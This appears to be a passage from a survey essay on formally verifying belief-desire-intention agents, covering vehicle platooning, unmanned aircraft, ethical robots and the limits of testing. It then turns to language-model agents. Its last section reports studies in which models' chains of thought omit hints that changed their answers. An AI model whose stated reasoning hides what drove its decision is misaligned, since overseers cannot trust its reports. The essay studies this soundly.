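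That check would catch a program that breaks one of the formulas, but not a difference between the program and the automaton that no formula covers. Suppose that, after an unusual sequence of messages, the program sent a second request to join, and the automaton had no such step. Uppaal would never examine how the leader handles the second request, which might matter because the leader in the Uppaal model handles only one request at a time. The AJPF properties that Kamali and colleagues print also all concern a following vehicle, although the leader's program is the one that must wait for the gap before sending an agreement.

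Another risk of models made by hand is that they may not match their published description, as the paper's timings show. The paper gives 20 ± 5 seconds for changing lane, and 10 ± 5 seconds each for setting the spacing and for closing up to the vehicle ahead. Joining involves one lane change, one closing up and two changes of spacing, which add up to 30 to 70 seconds. But the property that Uppaal proved gives 50 to 90 seconds. The automata must contain extra delays or different durations from those in the text, and a reader can't tell which.

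The agent also lacks two procedures that a real platoon would need. One keeps the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay, and the other dissolves it if the delay is permanent. When Kamali and colleagues added them, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property. They ran the verified program, without these procedures, in a racing simulator and on small outdoor rovers.

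*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a controller for the lane change, which the earlier work had assumed to be safe. Each vehicle has a reservation, the stretch of road it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lane, it makes a claim on a stretch of the next lane to signal that it intends to move there. If the claim overlaps with another vehicle's claim or reservation, the controller waits, and gives up after a time limit. If there is no overlap, the controller turns the claim into a reservation and the vehicle changes lane.

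Linker had already used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that no two vehicles' reservations ever overlap if every vehicle keeps its distance from those ahead and behind, and no vehicle turns a claim into a reservation while the claim overlaps with another vehicle's space. Kamali, Linker and Fisher showed that the new controller meets the condition on claims. They assumed that all other traffic meets it too, and that every vehicle, including the one under the new controller, keeps its distance. The safety result therefore doesn't cover situations where another driver cuts in without looking.

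They did not run AJPF again, arguing that the earlier proofs still apply because the new controller exchanges the same messages with the agent in the same possible orders as the old one. This argument is sound if the agent program is identical, but the paper describes the agent's code as unchanged in one place and as reused "with only minor changes" in another. Anyone relying on the old proofs would need to know what the changes were. The new Uppaal checks, with a leader and four vehicles, confirmed that the system can't get stuck, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the old time limits still hold.

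### Unmanned aircraft and the rules of the air

Regulators can no longer take the pilot's decisions for granted when an aircraft is unmanned. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues point out that the manufacturer has to account for those decisions. Human pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, about 50 pages of British regulations. The researchers argue that proof that an agent also follows these rules would be powerful evidence for a regulator.

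Webster and colleagues began with three rules. Aircraft approaching head-on must turn right, aircraft near an aerodrome must make their turns to the left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission. They chose the two turning rules partly because these can conflict, for example when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. Their formula for the aerodrome rule adds the condition that nothing is approaching. A sensible pilot would make this exception, but the quoted rule does not contain it. Webster and colleagues say that the rules are imprecise and ambiguous, so translating them into logic involves deciding what they mean.

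*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to twenty-three properties of a simulated aircraft. The aircraft's Gwendolen agent, the Executive, regularly requests information from seven other systems, including the fuel sensor, the route planner and the sensor that detects other aircraft. Some of the properties come from the Rules of the Air, and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it.

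For the rule about head-on approaches, AJPF proved:

□(**B** intruderAircraft → ◇**B** flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

AJPF verified that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes that it is in the emergency avoidance phase. The formula does not mention turning right, and "eventually" sets no deadline. The planner calculates the turn and the flight control system carries it out, but AJPF checked neither of them. Webster and colleagues use the same formula for two other collision avoidance rules, on the grounds that the Executive has no other way to avoid a collision.

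The property about checking fuel before taxiing requires the Executive to have a belief about the fuel level whenever it starts to taxi. An Executive that taxis while believing the tank is empty still satisfies it. The formula is a fair translation of the experts' requirement, which was only that the commander should check the fuel, but it misses the purpose of the check. Another property would have to cover how the agent acts on its belief.

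For each property, Webster and colleagues give the rule, the formula and a short argument that the formula captures the rule under stated assumptions. The assumptions are typically that the sensors are accurate, the planner finds good routes and the flight control system follows them. They offer this record and the AJPF result as evidence for certification. The record is useful to a regulator because it identifies the systems that need other tests. The checks also helped the programmers, who traced and corrected an error after AJPF showed that an early version of the Executive violated one of the properties.

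Some rules involve distances, which the Executive's messages do not contain. One requires an aircraft to stay at least 500 feet away from others. To check it, Webster and colleagues built a more detailed environment based on a manoeuvre they had recorded in a flight simulator. Two aircraft fly towards each other, and the Executive receives the belief `separationUnsafe` exactly when they are less than 500 feet apart. Using AJPF, they proved that the Executive never holds this belief. Unlike most belief properties, this one concerns physical distance, though only between simulated aircraft.

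AJPF examined very few situations. The basic check covered a single run, in which one intruder approached head-on at constant altitude and the sensor detected it at 20,000 feet. Webster and colleagues then varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, which added 1,000 cases. They had also reduced the Executive to the plans needed for avoiding other aircraft. They argue that model checking a single run offers more than an ordinary test, because the tool examines every state along the way and records how any violation came about. That helps in finding errors, but the result still does not cover an intruder that climbs or approaches from the side.

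The 2014 paper describes a proof of concept, not a certified aircraft. In a later paper on choosing landing sites, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu write that there is still no clear path for certifying an autonomous vehicle to make decisions now reserved for qualified pilots.

### Choosing between predicted outcomes

The simplest of these agents only have to react correctly to a fact such as `safe`, but others have to compare several bad options, using another component's assessment of each. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent for a taxi that moves around a grid. When a crash is unavoidable, the agent should hit the obstacle that would damage the vehicle least. They used AJPF to prove that the agent prefers low damage to moderate or high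 damage, and moderate to high.

The check covered 25,465 states, but only one arrangement, with one ride and three obstacles in fixed squares. The environment sets how damaging each obstacle is, and the agent accepts that classification. The property considers only damage to the vehicle, so it would hold for a taxi that hits a pedestrian to limit damage to itself, if the environment classified the pedestrian as low damage.

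Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, examined a more general version of this problem. In an earlier experiment, Winfield and two colleagues had programmed a small robot to reach a target while keeping "humans", played by other robots, from falling into a hole. Before acting, the robot simulated each available action to predict what would happen to everyone. A component called the consequence engine then removed the actions with worse outcomes. With one human in danger, the robot always diverted it. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

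Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the consequence engine as a small program on the AIL. Each outcome has a severity score, and each type of actor has a priority. The selection rule is:

1. Take the type of actor with the highest priority, which is humans.
2. For each action, add up the severity scores of everything predicted to happen to actors of that type.
3. Keep only the actions with the lowest total.
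4. Repeat with the next type of actor, which is the robot, using only the actions that remain.

If several actions are left at the end, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its target. Suppose that a collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10, as the earlier experiment suggested, and that the simulation returns these predictions:

| Action | Prediction | Human total | Robot total |
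|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the target | The human falls into the hole | 10 | 0 |
| Block the human from the near side | The human and the robot collide | 4 | 4 |
| Block the human by crossing the hole | They collide and the robot falls in | 4 | 14 |

The rule first removes "continue", because it has the highest human total. It then compares the robot totals of the remaining two and selects blocking from the near side. The robot's total only matters when the human totals are equal, so no amount of damage to the robot can outweigh even slight harm to a human. Dennis and colleagues see this as a limitation, because they would like to allow a robot to come a little too close to a person if this saves it from destruction.

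To verify the rule separately from any particular scenario, they gave the consequence engine four abstract actions. For each action, the environment randomly included or left out four predictions: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human collides with something, and the robot collides with something. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, and AJPF explored all of them. It proved, among other things:

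- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for all the other actions.
- If it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, then every other action has a predicted outcome at least as bad in the order of priorities: the human in the hole, the human in a collision, or the robot in the hole.

These properties follow from the rule by simple arithmetic. With the scores above, an action that puts the human in the hole has a human total of at least 10, and any other action has a human total of at most 4. The check is still worthwhile because it shows that the program implements the rule.

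Dennis and colleagues had to change the engine before they could check it. AJPF can only examine properties of beliefs, goals and actions, and the engine had none of these, so they made it store the predictions and the selected actions as beliefs. The properties concern these stored predictions, which AJPF cannot compare with what happens afterwards. If the simulation wrongly predicted that every action was safe, all the totals would be zero and the engine would keep every action. The robot would then head for its target while a human fell into the hole, and both properties would still hold.

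The rule also always leaves at least one action, however bad, because some action always has the lowest total. If the simulation includes only bad actions, the engine selects the least bad and can't propose a better one. The simulation also covers only one action at a time, so the engine can't detect that an apparently harmless move will leave only harmful moves afterwards.

A second set of checks used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target, and that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never believes that the human has fallen in. AJPF could not prove that humans never fall, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and the human. The probabilistic model checker PRISM calculated that one human never falls and the other falls with a probability of about 72%. At least one human is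 therefore safe in every run and both are safe in about 28%, compared with 58% and 9% for the physical robots. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their cruder simulation, in which the robot can reach any square in one step. Because the outcome depends so much on the surroundings, we learn little about how many people the robot will save by verifying the engine's choices.

The same division appears in earlier work on autonomous vehicles by Dennis, Fisher and others, where the agent selects whole plans instead of single actions. They proved that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it chooses the least unethical one. The guarantee is again limited by the agent's information about each plan.

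### What later robot designs keep

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next, using plans that people wrote in advance. Machine learning handles only narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in camera images. Luckcuck and colleagues divide the work this way because people can inspect the agent's logic relatively easily and AJPF can verify its decisions before the robot operates.

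They also use the agent's explicit plans to explain the robot's actions, which the earlier projects mostly did not attempt. All sensor information passes through the agent or is copied to it, and a second component, the Explainer, records which belief triggered which plan. An operator could ask why the robot avoided a certain point and learn that it believed there was an obstacle on the way. A nuclear inspector could ask why the robot can't go somewhere. The Explainer would have the agent try to select a plan for that destination, without carrying it out, and would then report which condition failed. For the cruise control agent, the answer to "why can't you accelerate?" would be that the guard of Speed up fails because the belief `safe` is missing.

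Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the robot or the Explainer, so their proposal is better evidence of what they want to keep from the earlier work than of what robots now run. They expect the design to also work for robots that learn new plans, provided that the agent and the Explainer can both read them. Readable plans may be enough for explanations, but an AJPF proof made beforehand would not cover plans learned later.

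## What does exhaustive checking cost, and would testing do as well?

AJPF is slow even on small problems. It needed nine hours to check the two garbage robots, which Spin had checked in about a minute. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2018) reports that a check typically takes minutes or hours, and days in extreme cases. Researchers have found several ways to speed up checking, but each gives up some of what made the original proofs convincing. Testing the agent on selected cases is the obvious alternative, but BDI agents are also hard to test.

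### Why each state takes so long

AJPF usually has to run the interpreter through a whole reasoning cycle on Java PathFinder's slow virtual machine to reach each new state, which is why each one took about 57,000 instructions in the manual's example. In Dennis and colleagues' experience, AJPF spends most of its time generating states and relatively little checking the formula against them. Spin is faster partly because it turns a model into a compiled C program.

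Much of the work in each cycle is logical inference. When the cruise control agent adopts its goal, the interpreter tests the guard of Speed up by applying the rule for `can_accelerate`. It looks for `safe` in the belief base, then searches the whole belief base to confirm that the two facts about the driver are missing. The guard of Hold back requires the same search again. AJPF then looks for `safe` once more to evaluate the property. Dennis and colleagues gave the AIL an inference procedure like that of Prolog, a logic programming language. The conditions of one rule can depend on other rules, so a single guard can lead to a long chain of searches. The interpreter repeats this work in every state, even if the agent's beliefs have not changed.

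### Each percept doubles the inputs

Each independent yes-or-no percept doubles the number of inputs that an agent can receive after an action, so *n* percepts give 2ⁿ inputs.

AJPF processed about 3.5 states per second in the longest satellite check. If each input took as long as one state, trying every input after a single action would take about five minutes for 10 percepts, three and a half days for 20, and nearly ten years for 30. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more percept in the same time.

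Even with state matching, AJPF has to generate an input and run the agent on it before it can detect that the resulting state has already been visited.

Verifiers can reduce the number of inputs to check by ruling out some combinations. For example, eight facts that each place a satellite close to a different position give 256 inputs, but only nine if verifiers assume that at most one fact is true at a time. The proof then doesn't cover a faulty sensor that reports two positions at once.

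### Removing code that doesn't affect the property

Property-based slicing deletes the parts of a program that can't affect the property being checked. Bordini and colleagues started work on it alongside their work on translators, and published a method for agent programs in 2009.

Suppose the cruise control agent had an extra plan that adds the belief `refuel_soon` when the agent comes to believe `fuel_low`. If no other plan tests either belief, the extra plan can't affect whether the agent accelerates without believing `safe`. A slicer can delete the plan and the percept `fuel_low`, which reduces the inputs from 32 to 16.

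The proof then depends on the slicer having found every connection between the plans. A slice also works for only one property or a group of similar ones, so a property about refuelling would need a different slice. Dennis and colleagues had not yet tried slicing in AJPF when they wrote the 2018 paper.

### Handing the states to Spin

As AJPF searches, it builds a compact graph that records the transitions between states and whether each statement in the property, such as B(car, safe), is true in each state. Dennis, Fisher and Webster changed AJPF so it can write this graph to a file for another model checker. Hunter and colleagues had already done this for Brahms, a language for simulating how people work.

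For the five-state version of the cruise control agent, the file for Spin would have five short entries. The entry for state 0 would record that the last action is not "accelerate" and that the agent does not believe `safe`, then allow a jump to state 1 or state 4. The file would omit the agent's other beliefs and its intentions.

Dennis and colleagues measured the effect of a longer formula when checking the agent that leads a group of four satellites. The property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. They lengthened the formula by adding assumptions, mostly that once the leader believes it has told a satellite its position, it eventually believes that the satellite is maintaining that position.

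| Assumptions in the formula | AJPF alone | Export from AJPF | Check in Spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 5 | Failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

The export saves almost no time for a single property. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, claimed efficiency gains, especially for complex properties, but these measurements don't support that. However, Spin could check the longest formula, while AJPF ran out of memory for nested calls when building the automaton for it.

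The export is more useful when there are several properties to check. The five checks that AJPF completed took about 80 minutes in total. The longest formula contains all the statements in the others, so one 22-minute export should be enough for all six, and Spin needs about another minute to check them. A property that involves any other belief requires a new export.

The export took nearly twice as long for the longest formula as for the shortest, although the agent was the same. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the number of statements, because AJPF re-evaluates each one after every interpreter step.

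Exporting the graph has three disadvantages:

- **No early stopping.** AJPF can no longer abandon a run once it satisfies an "eventually" property, because a graph meant for several properties has to include the rest of the run.
- **No slicing.** A slice removes code that other properties may need.
- **A second tool to certify.** For safety-critical software, developers may have to show regulators that their verification tools are reliable, which can be very expensive. With the export, they would have to do this for Spin as well as AJPF, and possibly for the combination.

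Spin's checking of temporal formulas, however, has been developed over decades, and Dennis and colleagues admit that there is much less assurance that AJPF's version is correct.

### Probabilities in place of "all" or "none"

In AJPF, a property is false if a single unlucky run violates it, whereas PRISM can calculate the probability that the property holds, as it did for the robot searching for a moving human.

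Dennis and colleagues used the model checkers AJPF and PRISM on an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects 90% of potential collisions. AJPF shows that the aircraft does not always evade a potential collision, because the radar misses some. AJPF can prove that the aircraft evades if it *believes* there will be a collision, but this would also be true with a much worse radar. PRISM calculates that the aircraft evades a potential collision with a probability of 0.9.

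The programmer of the environment lists the possible outcomes of each random event and their probabilities. In normal operation, the program picks an outcome at random. During model checking, AJPF tries every outcome and labels each branch with its probability. In effect, PRISM multiplies the probabilities along each run and adds up these products for the runs that satisfy the property.

The answer of 0.9 was a test of the method, since it is the radar's reliability. The calculation is more informative when several uncertain events combine. If the aircraft had ten such encounters on a flight and the radar's errors were independent, its probability of evading all ten would be about 35%.

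Engineers need a realistic probability for every random event, which the random environments in the earlier AJPF checks do not provide. They allow `safe` to be present or absent, but this doesn't mean the two are equally likely. The aircraft examples are also tiny. The largest had 408 states, which AJPF took 19 seconds to generate and PRISM took about a second to check.

### Translating the language directly

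Yang and Holvoet use two fast model checkers, NuSMV and the probabilistic Storm, instead of Java PathFinder. They developed vGOAL, an extension of GOAL for specifying safe decisions, and a translator that turns vGOAL specifications into models for these checkers. The translator uses the same decision procedure as the vGOAL interpreter to find which states can follow a given one. When the agents' beliefs and current goals are the same as in an earlier state, it reuses the earlier decisions, which avoids some of the repeated inference that slows down AJPF. Yang and Holvoet also prove on paper that the model behaves as the vGOAL specification does.

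Yang and Holvoet's example is a system of three mobile robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. With one delivery for each robot, the smallest model had 1,799 states, and the translator took 90 seconds to generate it. With three deliveries each, the model had 45,743 states, and the whole process took more than seven hours. NuSMV took only about 24 minutes of that, so generating the states was still the slowest step. Yang and Holvoet did not run AJPF on the same example, so their results don't show how much faster their approach is.

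A faster way to look for errors is to check each robot on its own with all its deliveries, then check the three robots together with every combination of one delivery each. For the largest example, this took 25 minutes instead of seven hours. Any error it finds is real, but finding none does not prove that the system is correct. It could miss an error that occurs only when one robot is on its second delivery and another is still on its first.

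*CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, checks agents written in the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), a language that extends AgentSpeak. It represents an agent as a bigraph, a diagram of nested and linked parts, and each rule in the definition of CAN as a rule for changing the diagram. A tool called BigraphER applies these rules in every possible way, and PRISM checks the result. Users don't need to know temporal logic, because they can write requirements in fixed English phrases such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds".

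In one example checked with CAN-verify, a drone runs two tasks side by side, analysing dust and taking photos. The dust task takes up the memory and later needs free storage, and the photo task takes up the storage and later needs free memory. If each task takes its first resource before the other finishes, neither can continue. CAN-verify showed that the mission does not always succeed. If the programmer changes the plan so that the tasks run one after the other, the mission always succeeds.

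The approach still suffers from state explosion. In another example, a robot patrols a building. The time to build the model grew exponentially, from a few seconds to a few hours, as Xu and colleagues increased the number of floors to 20. They consider this acceptable because programmers would use the tool while designing an agent. In both examples, only the agent's own actions change its beliefs, but AJPF's random environments can change them in any way after each action.

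### First plan or any plan

AJPF checks an interpreter, whereas CAN-verify checks the definition of a language. Xu and colleagues point out that an interpreter and a definition can differ when several plans are applicable. Gwendolen selects the first one in the list, but most language definitions allow any of them.

Suppose a programmer rewrites two of the cruise control agent's plans to work like "if" and "else":

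```
+!at_speed_limit : not believes safe <- hold back.
+!at_speed_limit : (no condition)    <- accelerate.
```

In Gwendolen, the agent never accelerates without believing `safe`, because the first plan always takes precedence when that belief is missing. AJPF could prove this, but the proof would not apply to an interpreter that may select any applicable plan. That interpreter could run the same program but choose the second plan when `safe` is missing, and the car would accelerate.

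If a property holds on all runs when the interpreter may choose any applicable plan, it also holds when the interpreter always takes the first one. The same isn't true of properties that only require some run to succeed, because that run may depend on choosing a later plan. Proofs that allow any plan also take longer because there are more runs to check.

### How many tests would be enough?

In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the ways a BDI agent can pursue a goal. They treated each way as a path, a sequence of actions that each succeed or fail. Under a strict testing standard, tests must cover every path.

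The number of paths depends on what the agent does when a plan fails. On many BDI platforms, it tries another applicable plan, and the goal fails only if all the plans fail. Suppose a goal has two plans, *a* and *b*, with one action each. Without failure handling, there are four paths, since the agent picks one plan and it either succeeds or fails. With failure handling, there are six:

- *a* succeeds
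- *b* succeeds
- *a* fails, then *b* succeeds
- *b* fails, then *a* succeeds
- *a* fails, then *b* fails
- *b* fails, then *a* fails

The difference becomes enormous when plans have subgoals. Winikoff and Cranefield describe this structure as a goal-plan tree. In the smallest tree in their comparison, each goal has two plans. Each plan in the bottom layer has one action. Each plan above that layer has two subgoals, with one action before them, one between them and one after them.

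Let *S* and *F* be the numbers of ways in which one subgoal can succeed and fail. A plan can succeed in *s* = *S*² ways, because each of its two subgoals can succeed in *S* ways. It can fail at the first action (1 way), the first subgoal (*F*), the middle action (*S*), the second subgoal (*SF*) or the last action (*S*²), so *f* = 1 + *F* + *S* + *SF* + *S*².

Without failure handling, a goal with two such plans can succeed in 2*s* ways and fail in 2*f* ways. With failure handling, it can succeed in 2*s* + 2*fs* ways, because either plan may succeed immediately or after the other has failed. It can fail in 2*f*² ways, because both plans have to fail, in either order. Because *f* multiplies *s* and itself, the numbers grow much faster:

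| Layers of goals | Succeed, without failure handling | Fail, without failure handling | Succeed, with failure handling | Fail, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | about 6.33 × 10¹² | about 1.82 × 10¹³ |

The tree with three layers has only 62 actions, but failure handling increases the number of paths from 742 to more than 24 trillion. At a thousand tests per second, testing every path would take almost 800 years.

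The agent nevertheless becomes far more reliable. In a slightly larger example, with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, Winikoff and Cranefield assume that each action fails 5% of the time. With three layers, the probability that the top goal fails drops from 72% to less than 1%.

Most of these paths may involve an unrealistic number of failures, so Winikoff and Cranefield also count the paths with at most two failed actions in the tree with two layers. There are 426, out of 2,946 in total, which is still many for a program with only 14 actions.

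The count also assumes that the agent may try the plans in any order, because different plans may be applicable at different times. If it always tried them in the same order, the same reasoning would give about 55 million paths for the tree with three layers, instead of 24 trillion.

With state matching, an exhaustive check does not have to follow every path separately, so the number of paths is a better guide to how hard a program is to test than to how hard it is to model check. Even so, Winikoff and Cranefield considered formal methods for agents not yet ready for real-world use.

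### A weaker standard for tests

Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeats the analysis with a much weaker standard called "all edges", which only requires the tests to take each branch in the program at least once, in any combination. For the tree with 62 actions, 141 tests are enough.

Whether BDI programs are harder to test than ordinary ones now depends on the example. An ordinary program with 62 statements needs at most 62 tests, or 122 if it has one exception handler, which is code that runs when something goes wrong. One handler is realistic for a program of that size, and the BDI program needs only slightly more tests, 141. In two of the three larger examples, the BDI program also needs more tests, but in the third it needs 1,585, compared with up to 6,940 for the ordinary program. Under the stricter standard, BDI programs were harder to test in every case.

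Winikoff emphasises that "all edges" is generally considered the minimum, and that there are good reasons to prefer "all paths" for agents, because their behaviour depends on what happened before. For example, the faulty cruise control agent waits and then accelerates. A test on a clear road uses Speed up, a test that starts too close to the car in front uses Hold back, and a test in which the gap closes after the car has accelerated uses Brake. All three tests can pass even though the program has a fatal error, which appears only if `safe` disappears during the wait. The satellite program had also passed its tests before model checking showed that it lacked plans for some situations.

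Testing every path would not prove the program correct either, because the same path can give different results for different numbers. Testing the satellite's pressure threshold with a reading of 0.5 gives little evidence about what happens at 0.99.

### Proof, simulation and experiment

Model checking, simulation and physical experiments are most useful in combination, because each can test assumptions that the others rely on. Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe a task that needs all three. A robot hands a table leg to a person, who attaches it to a table. Before letting go, the robot has to judge from the person's gaze and hand position whether they are ready to take it. The researchers want to calculate the probability that the robot drops the leg.

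AJPF could check that the robot never lets go unless it believes the person is ready. Measuring how often that belief is wrong would require experiments with people. A simulation could cover many more combinations of movements and timing than people could act out in a laboratory. PRISM could then combine the measured error rates with the robot's decisions to estimate how often it drops the leg.

Researchers can also use BDI agents to generate the simulation tests. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) describes a method for testing robots that work with people. BDI agents represent the robot's code, its sensors and actuators, and its environment. To produce a test, the researchers choose a set of beliefs for some of the agents to send to the others, then run the whole system once. The paper argues that BDI agents suit this task because they can imitate human decisions,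 such as when to reach for an object. It compares the method with tests generated by model checking and with pseudorandom tests.

Results from one method can also expose errors in another. A counterexample from AJPF is a sequence of events that engineers can recreate in a simulation to see whether it could really happen. Experiments can also show that a model is wrong. The robot that tried to keep two "humans" out of a hole saved both of them far less often than PRISM had calculated.

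## What becomes of beliefs, goals and intentions when a language model deliberates?

Suppose an engineer replaces the cruise control agent's seven plans with a language model that chooses each command. The engineer still wants the car to accelerate only when the agent believes `safe`. In the BDI program, believing `safe` meant that `safe` was in the belief base, but the new controller has no belief base.

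### The two cycles side by side

The context is the whole text that the model receives in one call. It takes over most of what the belief base, the goals and the intentions did:

| Step | BDI agent | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The interpreter collects the current percepts as facts | The scaffold turns readings and tool results into text |
| Update beliefs | The interpreter adds new facts and deletes those it no longer perceives | The scaffold adds the new text to the context, usually leaving the old text in place |
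| Match triggers | The interpreter finds the plans whose trigger fits an event | There is no separate step; the scaffold calls the model again after each result |
| Test guards | The interpreter evaluates each guard against the belief base | The model generates text, which may or may not discuss the relevant conditions |
| Select | The interpreter takes the first applicable plan, or uses a selection function | The model's output names an action, which need not come from any list |
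| Execute | The interpreter carries out one step of an intention | The scaffold reads the action out of the text and carries it out, or returns an error |

Deleting a belief has no direct counterpart in a language model agent. When the gap to the car in front closes, a BDI interpreter removes `safe`, and any guard that requires it then fails. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a belief revision function in the classic BDI cycle that keeps new percepts from contradicting existing beliefs. A typical language model scaffold adds "distance safe: no" below the earlier "distance safe: yes", so choosing the right action depends on the model giving the later line precedence. An engineer can avoid this by rebuilding the context from the current readings before each call.

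Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe the same difference by comparing language models with the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s. Those systems had a "Tell" operation, which added a fact permanently, and an "Ask" operation, which derived answers from the stored facts. A language model has no real "Tell". If a user types that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this during the conversation, but its stored knowledge does not change. The model also handles "Ask" differently, by generating a plausible continuation instead of deriving an answer from stored facts.

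When a language model deliberates, guards no longer exist as separate objects. The engineer can write "accelerate only if the distance is safe" in the prompt, and the model may well generate "the distance is not safe, so I will brake". This reads like the evaluation of a guard, but no code checks whether the distance is safe and blocks the acceleration if it is not.

The plan library also disappears. The cruise control agent can do only what its seven plans specify, whereas a model may combine commands in ways nobody wrote down, or output a command that does not exist. Bădică and colleagues consider this way of using tools more adaptable to new situations, but less predictable and harder to verify. Failure also changes, because a Gwendolen interpreter raises an event when no plan fits a goal, while a language model produces some output whatever the situation.

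### What a belief has to do

The proofs about BDI agents rely on two properties of their beliefs:

- **Readability.** Anyone with access to the program's state can determine exactly whether the agent holds a belief.
- **Control.** The same belief decides which plans apply.

AJPF has both because it evaluates its belief operator with the same procedure that tests the guards. Its result therefore explains why the agent acted. The car could accelerate only because a guard requiring `safe` had succeeded.

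Explaining an action requires both properties. Suppose the new controller keeps an accurate log of `safe`, but the log has no influence on the model. An engineer could check that the log contained `safe` every time the car accelerated, but this would describe the circumstances of each decision and not its cause. If the model's choice instead depended on some internal estimate of the distance that nobody could locate, the decision would have a cause that no tool could check.

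Fisher, Dennis and Webster distinguish between an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous option and one that chooses it by mistake. Telling the two apart also requires both properties, because an investigator has to know what the agent believed and whether its choice followed from those beliefs. A language model agent has three candidates for the missing beliefs: the scaffold's records, the model's stated reasoning and the model's internal activations.

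### Records kept by the scaffold

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps beliefs to an agent's record of the world and its memory. This record is readable if the scaffold stores it as structured data, such as a field `safe` that is true or false.

Records in ordinary prose are harder for a checker to read because it needs formal statements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which language models translated text into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that lists the conditions and effects of each action. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. These figures come from one benchmark and may not apply to simple sensor logs.

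Control is the harder problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid one square at a time towards a goal. The prompt contained the whole grid, so the record was complete and correct. The share of optimal moves was 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids, 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids and 66.6% in the most maze-like grids.

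A bad move in a maze doesn't prove that the model's output ignored the record, because finding the best route is hard even with a correct map. Walking into a wall is clearer evidence. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent had to collect a key and open a door to reach the goal. They describe three moves into a wall where the model, when they asked it separately, correctly answered that the direction was blocked. These hand-picked examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

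A scaffold can add control by rejecting "accelerate" whenever its own record of `safe` is false. The record then has both properties for that one rule, but the rule is part of the scaffold and doesn't explain why the model proposed to accelerate.

### What the model states

Many current models generate a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, and it often has the form of a guard evaluation followed by a decision, but the stated reasons may not have produced that decision.

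One way to test this is to plant a hint in a question and see whether the model changes its answer. If it does, an accurate account of its reasons should mention the hint. In the cruise control case, a passenger's remark might make the agent accelerate while its stated reason is a clear road. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. The lowest rate for any kind of hint was 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young set out to extend, had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

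These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure acknowledgement. Young had earlier applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models suppress the information in their answers, but the answers may omit it just because they are short.

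*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a search for certain words can mislead. That is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account. But a verifier who wants to know which conditions led to an action still has a problem if the text leaves out a decisive one.

Researchers can also measure when a model's answer is settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations, interrupted the reasoning to force an answer, and asked another language model to judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

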